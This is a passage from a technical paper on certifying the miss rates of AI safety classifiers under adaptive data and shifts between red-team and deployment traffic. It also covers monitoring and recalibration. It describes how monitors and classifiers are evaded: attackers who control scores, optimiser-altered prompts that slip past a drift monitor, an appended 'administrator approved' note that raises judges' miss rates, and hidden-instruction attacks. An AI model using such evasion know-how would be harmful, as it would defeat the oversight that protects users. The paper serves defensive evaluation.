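$$\mathfrak R_n^{\mathrm{seq}}(\mathcal F)=\sup_{\mathbf z}\,\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,\ell_f\big(\mathbf z_t(\sigma)\big).$$

If all nodes at the same depth hold the same exchange, the expression inside the outer supremum is the ordinary complexity of that sample. The average conditional miss rate of $f$ is $\bar p_n(f)$. However the exchanges are generated, the expected largest gap $\bar p_n(f)-\hat R_S(f)$ over the class is at most $2\,\mathfrak R_n^{\mathrm{seq}}(\mathcal F)$.

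Thresholds on a line show how much adaptivity can weaken the bound. Suppose a classifier flags scores at or above a threshold between 0 and 1. The scores in a tree can follow a binary search, starting at 0.5 and moving higher after a plus sign and lower after a minus sign. For the signs $(+,-,+)$ the scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and a threshold of 0.7 misses the first and third and catches the second. Every path has a threshold that matches its signs in this way, so the complexity is ½ at every sample size and the bound is vacuous. The complexity was 0.0095 on 7,000 independent exchanges. The class has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the deepest tree on which a class can produce every pattern of signs along the corresponding path.

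An attacker who controls the scores could produce such a failure. At each step the attacker picks two scores $x<y$ inside the interval of remaining thresholds and sends one of them, each with equal probability. After sending $y$, the attacker keeps the thresholds between $x$ and $y$, and after sending $x$, those below $x$. The surviving thresholds have caught every exchange, but whenever the attacker sent $y$, they would have missed $x$, which was equally likely. The attacker sends $y$ on about half the steps, so a threshold with no observed misses has an average conditional miss rate of about 25%, however long the campaign lasts (illustrative).

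This attack needs ever finer control of the score. If scores have 16 bits, there are at most 65,537 distinct thresholds, and the union bound with Azuma–Hoeffding gives a margin of 3.2 points for 7,000 exchanges. The same argument extends all the earlier margins for finite lists of classifiers to adaptive data, with $\bar p_n(f)$ in place of $R_Q(f)$.

A ramp loss also removes the problem. A sequential cover at scale $\varepsilon$ is a set of trees of numbers such that for every classifier and every path, some tree in the set stays within $\varepsilon$ of the classifier's losses along that path. The best tree may differ from one path to another. For thresholds with a ramp of width $\gamma$, about $1/(2\gamma\varepsilon)$ evenly spaced thresholds approximate the loss on every possible score, and therefore on every tree. Rakhlin and colleagues show that Dudley's bound then carries over with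 the same constants,

$$\mathfrak R_n^{\mathrm{seq}}(\mathcal G)\le\sup_{\mathbf z}\,\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\tau,\mathcal G,\mathbf z)}\,d\tau\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of losses and $N(\tau,\mathcal G,\mathbf z)$ is the size of the smallest sequential cover on the tree $\mathbf z$. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still treats these trees and covers as the standard tools for adaptive data.

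For a linear probe, the bound of $1/\sqrt n$ on the complexity of the scores still holds. Its proof only requires the cross terms $\sigma_s\sigma_t\,x_s\cdot x_t$ to average to zero, and they still do because the later sign is independent of both exchanges and of the earlier sign. Passing from scores to ramp losses is harder because the contraction lemma of Rakhlin and colleagues has an extra factor of $8\,(1+4\sqrt2\ln^{3/2}(en^2))$, which is about 5,300 at 100,000 exchanges. This factor would increase the probe's complexity term from 0.063 to about 340 (illustrative).

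*Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (Block, Dagan and Rakhlin, 2021) removes the logarithmic factor for sufficiently simple classes and extends generic chaining to trees. The main difficulty is that the length of a link now depends on the random path, so a bound for links of known length doesn't apply. The paper proves a martingale inequality that compares each signed sum with the link's length along the path taken, which adds a doubly logarithmic term. The resulting high-probability bound has the same form as the one for independent data, but its universal constant is unspecified, so it gives a rate but can't certify deployment error.

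For neural networks, the explicit constants are far too large for the bound to be useful. Rakhlin and colleagues bound the sequential complexity of networks by multiplying the layers' norms, and each layer also multiplies the bound by 16 and a logarithmic factor. In an illustrative case with twelve layers, 4,096 inputs of size at most 1, all norms and slopes equal to 1 and 100,000 exchanges, the bound is about $10^{46}$.

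## Bounds when deployment traffic differs from red-team data

More red-team data brings the observed miss rate closer to $R_Q(f)$ but does not change the gap between deployment and red-team error, $R_P(f)-R_Q(f)$. For 98 misses in 7,000 independent exchanges, the exact certificate was 1.65%. A hundred times as many exchanges with the same observed rate would lower it to 1.42% (illustrative). Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call bounding error under distribution shift "fundamentally impossible without assumptions", so a developer needs assumptions it can defend.

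### Four kinds of shift

A change in prevalence, the share of exchanges that are harmful, causes the least trouble. It does not affect the miss rate or the false-positive rate, because the first is measured only on harmful exchanges and the second only on harmless ones. It does affect the share of flags that are correct. For example, with a miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 99.9% of flags are correct if half of all exchanges are harmful, but only 16% are correct if 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

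Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a similar effect in a system that sorts user requests and acts only when it is confident. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of correct actions fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new prevalence restored this share to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

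The mix of attack types matters more for misses, and red-teamers often change it on purpose. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to interrupt an AI agent, added 512 unsafe red-team examples to a collection of recorded agent behaviour. These examples focused on violations the recorded agents rarely committed. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9-fold and the share of incident-response failures grew 3.2-fold, while the share of violations driven by the user's request fell.

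Wording can change within a type, for instance when attackers use the same trick in another language or a longer conversation. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. The collections were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020) on two measures of text similarity. A classifier's miss rate on one collection may therefore be a poor guide to its miss rate on the other.

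Finally, the definition of harm can change, as it did when Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August 2026. A certificate computed under the old rules does not cover exchanges that only the new rules prohibit. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adapts existing safety classifiers to the policies of the companies that deploy them. Its corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed, but they require labelled examples of each policy. Comparing old and new traffic cannot replace those examples because, as Priye and colleagues point out, it gives no information about a change in the correct answers when the requests stay the same.

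### Total variation

From here on, probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ refer to harmful exchanges only, except where overall error is at issue. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of exchanges. The exchanges that a classifier misses are one such set, so

$$R_P(f)\le R_Q(f)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A distance of 0.1 adds 10 percentage points to the certificate, raising it from 1.65% to 11.65%. The worst case occurs when attackers replace a tenth of their attacks, all of which the classifier used to catch, with attacks that it always misses.

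Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a similar bound, but theirs adds twice the distance, which is more than necessary when each error is 0 or 1. One of the two problems they identify with the bound is that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long conversations have almost no conversations in common even if both come from the same distribution, so comparing them directly would put the distance near 1.

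The other problem is that the distance is taken over all sets of exchanges, including those unrelated to the classifier's errors. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) likewise note in *Domain Adaptation* that it can be large even when the classifier still performs well on the new data. For illustration, suppose each of a model's 4,096 activations follows an independent normal distribution, and every mean shifts by 0.05 standard deviations between red-teaming and deployment. The total variation distance would be 0.89, but the scores of a probe with typical weights would shift by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which would raise a 1.4% miss rate to 1.6%.

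### Importance weighting

If the developer knows how much more common each attack is in deployment than in red-teaming, they can correct for the difference. Let $w(z)=P(z)/Q(z)$ be the weight of exchange $z$. The weighted miss rate

$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(z_i)\,\ell_f(z_i)$$

has expectation $R_P(f)$, because multiplying by $w$ cancels $Q$ and leaves $P$.

Weighting the exchanges makes the error estimate less precise. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri measure this loss by the mean squared weight $D=\mathbb E_Q[w^2]$. The variance of the weighted average is at most $D/n$, so $n$ weighted exchanges give roughly the precision of $n/D$ unweighted ones. With $D=100$, 7,000 weighted exchanges are equivalent to about 70 unweighted ones.

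To illustrate, this happens when every deployment attack belongs to a type that makes up 1% of the red-team data. The weight is 100 for that type and 0 for all others, so only about 70 exchanges count. If the classifier missed one of them, the observed rate is still 1.4%, but the exact certificate is 6.6%.

For general weights with a largest value $M$, Cortes and colleagues prove that a classifier fixed in advance satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

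$$R_P(f)\le\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $M=D=100$, 7,000 exchanges and 95% confidence, the margin is 32 points. If the developer also trains on the sample, the bound has to hold for every classifier in the class. The version for unbounded weights shrinks only as $n^{-3/8}$, and with the same $D$ and $n$ its margin is about 240 points even for a class only as complex as a single threshold. Both margins are illustrative.

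A few large weights can dominate the estimate. In one simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the training data had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the target data, and a classifier trained with weights still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times the standard deviation, training succeeded fairly quickly. Small shifts in many directions are just as damaging. In the example with 4,096 slightly shifted activations, the mean squared weight is about 28,000, so 7,000 exchanges give an effective sample size of about 0.25.

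The method fails for attacks that $Q$ never produces, since no weight can apply to an attack that isn't in the sample. If such attacks make up 5% of harmful traffic and the classifier misses all of them, the true miss rate is almost 5 points higher than the weighted average. Cortes and colleagues assume that the weights are known, but a developer has to estimate them by finding harmful exchanges in deployment traffic and comparing them with red-team attacks.

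### The worst mix of known attack types

A developer who can't estimate how common each attack type is in deployment can allow for every possible mix. Suppose there are $K$ types, with miss rates $R_1,\dots,R_K$ and unknown shares $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in deployment. If attacks within each type have the same distribution as in red-teaming, then

$$R_P(f)=\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_kR_k\le\max_kR_k.$$

The table divides the 98 misses among five invented types. All figures are illustrative and treat the exchanges as independent.

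| Attack type | Exchanges | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Coded or misspelt text | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Request split over several messages | 1,200 | 25 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Less common languages | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 12.2% |

The certificate for the worst mix is 12.2%, compared with 1.65% for the mix the red-teamers happened to use. The developer doesn't need to divide the error probability among the five types, because the type with the highest true miss rate is fixed, though unknown, and the largest certificate can be too low only if that type's certificate is too low.

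Another few thousand attacks with hidden instructions would bring the 12.2% closer to 9%, but more role-play attacks would not change it. The certificate also falls to 7.5% if the developer can justify assuming that hidden instructions make up at most a fifth of deployment attacks. This calculation assigns half of the error probability to the bound for that type and half to the bound for the worst of the others.

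Both figures depend on a complete list of types. If 5% of deployment attacks belong to a type that no red-teamer tried, the certificate for the worst mix rises from 12.2% to 16.6%. The assumption about wording is also hard to defend for broad categories, and narrower categories contain fewer exchanges each. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) extends guarantees for mixtures of known sources to other target distributions. It measures the remaining difference by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of the mean squared weight.

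### The discrepancy bound

Total variation considers every set of exchanges, whereas Ben-David and colleagues consider only sets on which two classifiers from a class $\mathcal H$ disagree. Their bound is for overall error. Let $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ be the shares of all exchanges, harmful and harmless, that $f$ gets wrong under each distribution. Then every $f$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

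$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)\le\mathrm{err}_Q(f)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

where

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\big|,\qquad\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\mathrm{err}_P(f)\le\mathrm{err}_P(h^*)+\Pr_P[f\ne h^*]$. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ changes the probability of disagreement by at most the discrepancy. Under $Q$, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which has probability at most $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

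The proof requires $f$ to belong to $\mathcal H$, so for a fine-tuned language model $\mathcal H$ has to contain large networks. Enlarging $\mathcal H$ can never reduce the discrepancy, which may be close to 1 even for linear probes. For illustration, suppose $\mathcal H$ contains a probe that tells red-team exchanges from deployment exchanges with 95% accuracy on each, and a classifier that flags nothing. These two disagree on 95% of one distribution and 5% of the other, so the discrepancy is at least 0.9 and the bound adds at least 90 percentage points.

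The discrepancy is also hard to estimate from samples, because it is a supremum over pairs of classifiers and so requires uniform convergence. For linear probes with 4,096 weights and 100,000 unlabelled exchanges from each distribution, the sampling term in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues is about 4.0, or 400 percentage points, although their proof supports a term half as large. Mansour and colleagues (2009) replace the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, which can be bounded using covering numbers and Dudley's integral. The lower bound from linearly independent activation vectors also applies here, and it implies that their complexity terms add at least 33 percentage points for this probe, or 16 with a sharper constant that they mention. All these figures are illustrative.

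Finding the pair of classifiers that disagree most is also computationally intractable. In experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to tell two product categories apart. Its accuracy correlated well with the error of sentiment classifiers trained on one category and tested on the other. But this accuracy gives only a lower bound on the discrepancy, and a certificate requires an upper bound. The estimated distance from books and from DVDs to the target category, clothing, was already above 0.5.

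The joint error $\lambda$ is small if a single classifier does well on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues assume it is negligible for product reviews, since words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. They acknowledge that estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target distribution, and that a developer with enough of those labels would not need to adapt a classifier. For a safety classifier, $\lambda$ would be large if deployment used a different definition of harm from the red-team data.

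A bound on misses alone still requires labelled deployment traffic. If $\mathcal H$ contains a classifier that flags everything, $\lambda$ is zero because that classifier misses nothing under either distribution. But the discrepancy now compares harmful red-team exchanges with harmful deployment exchanges, and someone has to label deployment traffic to find the harmful ones.

Rosenfeld and Garg avoid the supremum over pairs by keeping $f$ fixed. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $f$ on labelled data from $Q$ and disagree with it on unlabelled data from $P$. Their bound is the observed error under $Q$, plus the increase in the critic's disagreement with $f$ from $Q$ to $P$, plus a sampling term. In an illustrative case with 7,000 exchanges from each distribution, the sampling term is 3.3 points. The bound holds if disagreement with $f$ increases at least as much for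 the critic as for the true labels. Across many shifts in 11 image datasets, a version that trained the critic on the outputs of $f$ gave a valid bound 98.9% of the time, and the bound was on average within about 15 points of the true error. For networks trained to make the two distributions look alike, it was valid 75% of the time.

The bound also depends on how well the critic is trained, since a weak critic makes it too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) addresses this problem. The losses used to train the critic are surrogates for the true disagreement, and if a surrogate is inconsistent, minimising it may not give the best critic even with unlimited data.

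Rosenfeld and Garg justify their assumption by arguing that neither the test distribution nor the true labels are chosen adversarially against $f$. This is a more serious problem for safety classifiers, because attackers do choose their inputs against $f$. Success on image datasets is therefore weak evidence that the assumption would hold for safety classifiers.

### Impossibility without deployment labels

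Many methods assume covariate shift, under which $P$ and $Q$ contain different exchanges but any given exchange has the same label under both. This is plausible for text if the definition of harm stays fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the assumption guarantees little.

Suppose the inputs are closely and evenly spaced points on a line. $Q$ produces only the odd-numbered points, which are all harmless, and $P$ produces only the even-numbered points, which are all harmful. Each point has only one label, so covariate shift holds. Every interval has nearly the same probability under $P$ as under $Q$, so the discrepancy for threshold classifiers is close to zero. Yet a threshold that fits $Q$ perfectly misses nearly every attack under $P$.

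The general theorem uses two possible sets of labels that agree on everything $Q$ can produce and disagree on everything $P$ can produce. The labelled sample from $Q$ and the unlabelled sample from $P$ look the same in both cases, so any method returns the same classifier. Its two possible error rates under $P$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The same argument applies to certificates, because a bound computed from these data has to be valid for both sets of labels. A small discrepancy and a small $\lambda$ together rule this out, as the discrepancy bound shows, but covariate shift combined with only one of them does not.

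Reweighting does not solve the problem. The same paper gives two tasks that have the same labelled data and the same unlabelled data, and differ only in the labels under $P$. Reweighting the training sample lowers the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

A less extreme ambiguity arises even when the developer knows the shift is of a common kind. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, the data determine a classifier's target accuracy only if they determine how likely each label is for each target input. They compare covariate shift with label shift, in which the share of harmful exchanges changes but harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same as before.

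For example, suppose a classifier flags every exchange that contains a certain keyword. In the labelled data, half of the exchanges are harmful, and the keyword appears in 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. In deployment, it appears in 68% of all exchanges. The developer would see these same data under either label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, 80% of deployment exchanges are harmful and the miss rate is still 20%. Under covariate shift, 60.8% are harmful and the miss rate is 10.5%.

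Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate of target accuracy, based on how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But in tests by Rosenfeld and Garg, it underestimated the true error in 70% of cases, so it can't serve as a certificate.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) also finds labelled source data and unlabelled target data insufficient, even if we assume that some representation of the inputs predicts the labels well in both distributions, because the data may not show which representation that is. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for guarantees that must hold separately for each class, as a certificate for misses requires. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner make very strong assumptions about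 how source and target are related, but still find that the required sample size grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible conversations is astronomically large.

These are worst-case results. Harmful requests resemble one another far more than odd and even points do, and a classifier trained on one attack often catches similar ones. This is a good reason to expect some transfer from red-teaming to deployment, but it is not enough to calculate how much.

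### Whether red-team attacks are harder than real ones

Defenders of red-team certificates can reply that real attacks are easier to catch than red-team attacks. Red-teamers are skilled, persistent and paid to find attacks that work, whereas most people who want something harmful probably ask for it directly. If so, then $R_P(f)\le R_Q(f)$, and a certificate for red-team attacks also covers deployment.

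Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of harmful deployment requests are plain and the classifier misses 0.1% of them, while the other 5% resemble the red-team attacks and it misses 1.4% of those. The deployment miss rate is then about 0.17%, so the 1.65% certificate is valid, though about ten times the actual rate. The bound requires no estimate of the distance between $P$ and $Q$, which may be very large.

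The importance weights show exactly what the argument needs. If $Q$ can produce every deployment attack, then

$$R_P(f)-R_Q(f)=\mathrm{Cov}_Q\big(w(z),\ell_f(z)\big),$$

because the weights have mean 1 under $Q$. The red-team miss rate is therefore an upper bound exactly when this covariance is zero or negative, which means that attacks more common in deployment than in red-teaming are, on average, no more likely to get through. Attacks that $Q$ never produces need a separate assumption, for instance that the classifier misses them no more often than it misses red-team attacks.

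This condition concerns how hard an attack is for the classifier to detect, and human effort is an imperfect guide to that. The classifier may immediately catch a role-play that a red-teamer spent hours writing, but miss a harmful request that an ordinary user writes in a language the red team did not cover.

Attackers can also make the covariance positive by dropping methods that fail. If deployment attackers start with the red-team mix of the five attack types in the table, then choose each type in proportion to its number of successes, the miss rate rises from 1.4% to 4.0%. It reaches 6.7% after a second round and approaches 9%, the rate for hidden instructions, with further rounds (illustrative figures). The classifier and the individual attacks stay the same throughout. The 12.2% certificate for the worst mix remains valid, but the 1.65% certificate fails after the first round.

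Whether the condition holds also depends on whom the certificate is meant to cover. It may well hold for the average user with a harmful request but fail for the few experts who could do the most damage. Outside experts did break a system that had survived a large bounty programme. Kaur's comparison of public prompt collections with real queries doesn't show whether the collections resemble real attacks, because those queries were mostly ordinary traffic. A collection can differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still be close to real attacks. Testing this would require a large body of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

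## Measured error on new data, monitoring and verification

### How far error moves

There is no public collection of real adversarial traffic, so the closest evidence on shift comes from testing classifiers on prompts written after their release. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly downloadable safety classifiers, known as guard models, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts place a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get into a client's database. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of the ten, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

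Accuracy combines misses and false positives, but the gap also appears in misses alone, so the different numbers of harmless prompts (about 500 public and only 10 new) don't explain it. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard-8B missed 9 to 10% of the harmful public prompts and 64 to 71% of the harmful new ones (illustrative).

Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data, but cautions that nobody can prove this from the results. The gap could also come from ordinary distribution shift, overfitting to a style of prompt, or real differences in capability. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. One example prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Public prompts are not always easy for this model either. In *CorrectGuard*,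 Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran it on 13 public datasets that included prompt injections and attempts to extract information, and its miss rate averaged 46%.

IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and Young suggests that such models may be the better choice against new attacks. However, this model classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly. It and the model with the second-smallest gap also had the highest error rates on harmless prompts, about 35%. Because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 93% on them.

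Much smaller changes to the text can also raise the miss rate. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) took 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, and appended the same 16-token note to each, suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 points for eight of the eleven language models tested as judges.

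*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a milder shift between calibration data and deployment. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older system, with separate classifiers for requests and replies, flagged 0.073%, and a single classifier that read both together flagged 0.038%. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, which favoured the developers, but they fell by different amounts, so one correction factor would not have worked for both systems. Two later two-stage systems flagged 0.036% and 0.050% of production traffic, partly because they can refuse only escalated exchanges.

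The table compares these changes with illustrative sampling margins at 95% confidence. The first three margins use Hoeffding's inequality, and the last is for an assumed WildChat sample of 100,000 conversations.

| Change in the data | Classifier | Measured change | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public to new prompts (Young) | Qwen3Guard-8B | Accuracy down 57.2 points | 10.2 points |
| Public to new prompts (Young) | Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | Accuracy down 6.5 points | 10.2 points |
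| Added approval note (Ray) | Eight of eleven judges | Miss rate up 20 to 60 points | 20.7 points |
| WildChat to production (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Single classifier for request and reply | Flag rate down 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

A shift as large as the one for Qwen3Guard-8B would be 38 times the 1.5-point margin for 7,000 exchanges.

The production figures are flag rates, not error rates, but they still put an upper bound on the false-positive rate because every false positive is a flag. As an illustration, if a million independent production queries produced 500 flags, the false-positive rate would be at most about 0.054% at 95% confidence. This bound requires no labelled queries, but there is no similar way to bound the miss rate without labels.

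### Monitoring without labels

A developer who can't measure misses directly can watch for changes in the classifier's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. The monitor raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, passed a limit. Leong ran 800 simulated streams with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every stream. In 86.8% of streams, the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

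This is an easy test, because the traffic switches abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with more gradual contamination, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up at least a fifth of the stream. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift when they made up 4%, but took about 930 prompts to do so.

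Real attacks may be much rarer. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a complete change in attack methods moves the cumulative curve by at most 0.01 percentage points. In an illustrative calculation, the curve's sampling margin only becomes that small at about 150 million exchanges.

The monitor can also miss attacks designed to fool the classifier. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an optimiser had altered to fool DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. DeBERTa scored most of them near 0.01, like harmless prompts, and its monitor detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, which the optimiser had not targeted, gave them an average score of 0.78, and its monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs. Harmless changes in traffic can also trigger alarms. When Leong mixed in conversations, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating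 on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a monitor that reads the classifier's internal activations. One probe estimates how likely each "safe" verdict is to be wrong, another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts, and the monitor counts suspicious estimates. In the main test, Llama Guard 3 screened recorded traffic while the share of items from a new harm category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 exchanges. The monitor detected the new category in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 items from the new category had arrived (illustrative), and their share was more than a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 assumed above. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 90 streams without drift. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected the new category in every run, slightly later,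 at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms.

Another option is to ask a stronger model whether each verdict is correct. Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and had it judge a guard model's decisions on a different dataset. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B classified 58% of inputs correctly on average, while GPT-5.4 judged 84% of the guard's decisions correctly and found 72% of its errors. For Qwen3Guard-8B, however, there were only 6 of 13 datasets on which GPT-5.4 did better than assuming that every verdict was correct. Some companies promise customers that not even a machine evaluator will read their text. For such cases, Faulkner and colleagues replaced the text with noisy binary fingerprints and used a small network as the evaluator, but the gain was at most 3 points. An evaluator of this kind is itself a safety classifier with an unknown error on new attacks,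 so its estimates can't certify the guard model.

### Recalibration after an alarm

After an alarm, the system could abstain on doubtful exchanges. Leong used conformal prediction to assign each exchange a set of plausible labels, with the system abstaining unless the set contained exactly one. Labelled calibration examples determine the cut-off for including a label, so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time if the distribution stays the same. To adjust for a shift, Leong trained a logistic classifier to tell old traffic from new and used its output as importance weights for the calibration examples.

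Reweighting the calibration examples had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, enough for the logistic classifier to separate old from new traffic perfectly, so every calibration example received the same minimum weight and the calibration was essentially unchanged. No diagnostic revealed the failure, and the effective sample size looked ideal at 300 out of 300. On paraphrased attacks, the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that contained the true label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 points.

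Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions worked much better on one type of shift, a collection of public jailbreaks, where it raised Llama Guard 3's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so importance weighting had no theoretical justification here. Leong also didn't measure how often the adjusted system abstained, which matters because a system that always returned both labels would include the true one every time without ever making a decision.

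Recalibration is more reliable with fresh labels. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, each alarm triggers an audit of 300 labelled exchanges, with up to three more audits if the first does not produce an acceptable update of the probes. An update passes if the system's recall (the share of harmful items it catches) and its rate of wrongly blocked items are no more than 5 points worse than before the drift, measured on another 300 exchanges. Updates passed in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels used per episode. In 13 episodes, no update passed even after the audit had used every available label.

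Passing the test is weak evidence of a repair. The recall measurements have a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance, and up to four updates are tested on the same 300 exchanges. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates improved recall on held-out data. Repairs can also hide later attacks, because the monitor then treats the new category as normal traffic. In two of five sequences of successive campaigns, a later campaign raised no alarm and so would not have triggered an audit.

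Priye and colleagues found that recalibration can sharply reduce how often a system acts. In their request-sorting task, they changed the correct answers while keeping the requests the same. At a 5% shift, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the share of correct actions to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests on which the system acted. At 10%, the recalibrated system did not act at all. Monitoring detected a smaller shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

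A shortage of harmful examples can have the same result. Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss at most 5% of harmful instructions, and every judge blocked everything. The sample size alone explains this, because with $n$ harmful examples and no misses, the calibration method can guarantee a miss rate of $1/(n+1)$ at best. Ray split the 35 harmful instructions in half, so $n$ was 17 or 18 and the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee was 5.3%, just above the target. At a target of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

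### The cost of labelling real traffic

A random sample from deployment requires no assumption about shift, because it comes from $P$ itself. By the rule of three, certifying a miss rate of at most 2% takes about 150 harmful exchanges without a miss. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to label about 1.5 million exchanges to find that many. At one minute each, that would take 25,000 hours. The figures in this part are illustrative.

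Even this assumes that the classifier is much better than the certificate requires. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of catching 150 harmful exchanges in a row. To have an 80% chance of certifying this classifier at a 2% miss rate, the developer would need about 970 harmful exchanges, or 9.7 million labels, and would allow up to 12 misses. Priye and colleagues describe the same effect for a 10% error target across 50 groups. An 80% chance of certification requires 450 examples per group if the true error is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

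Nearly all the labelling work is in the unflagged traffic. With a miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags about 900 of the 1.5 million exchanges, which take 15 hours to label. These include about 147 of the 150 harmful exchanges. The other three are among the roughly 1,499,100 unflagged exchanges.

Targeted sampling reduces the number of labels needed by searching where harm is more likely. Suppose 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, and a screen that uses little compute, such as a probe with a low threshold, selects 1% of traffic containing 90% of the harmful exchanges. Harmful exchanges then make up 0.9% of the selected traffic, so finding 150 takes about 17,000 labels, 90 times fewer than with random sampling.

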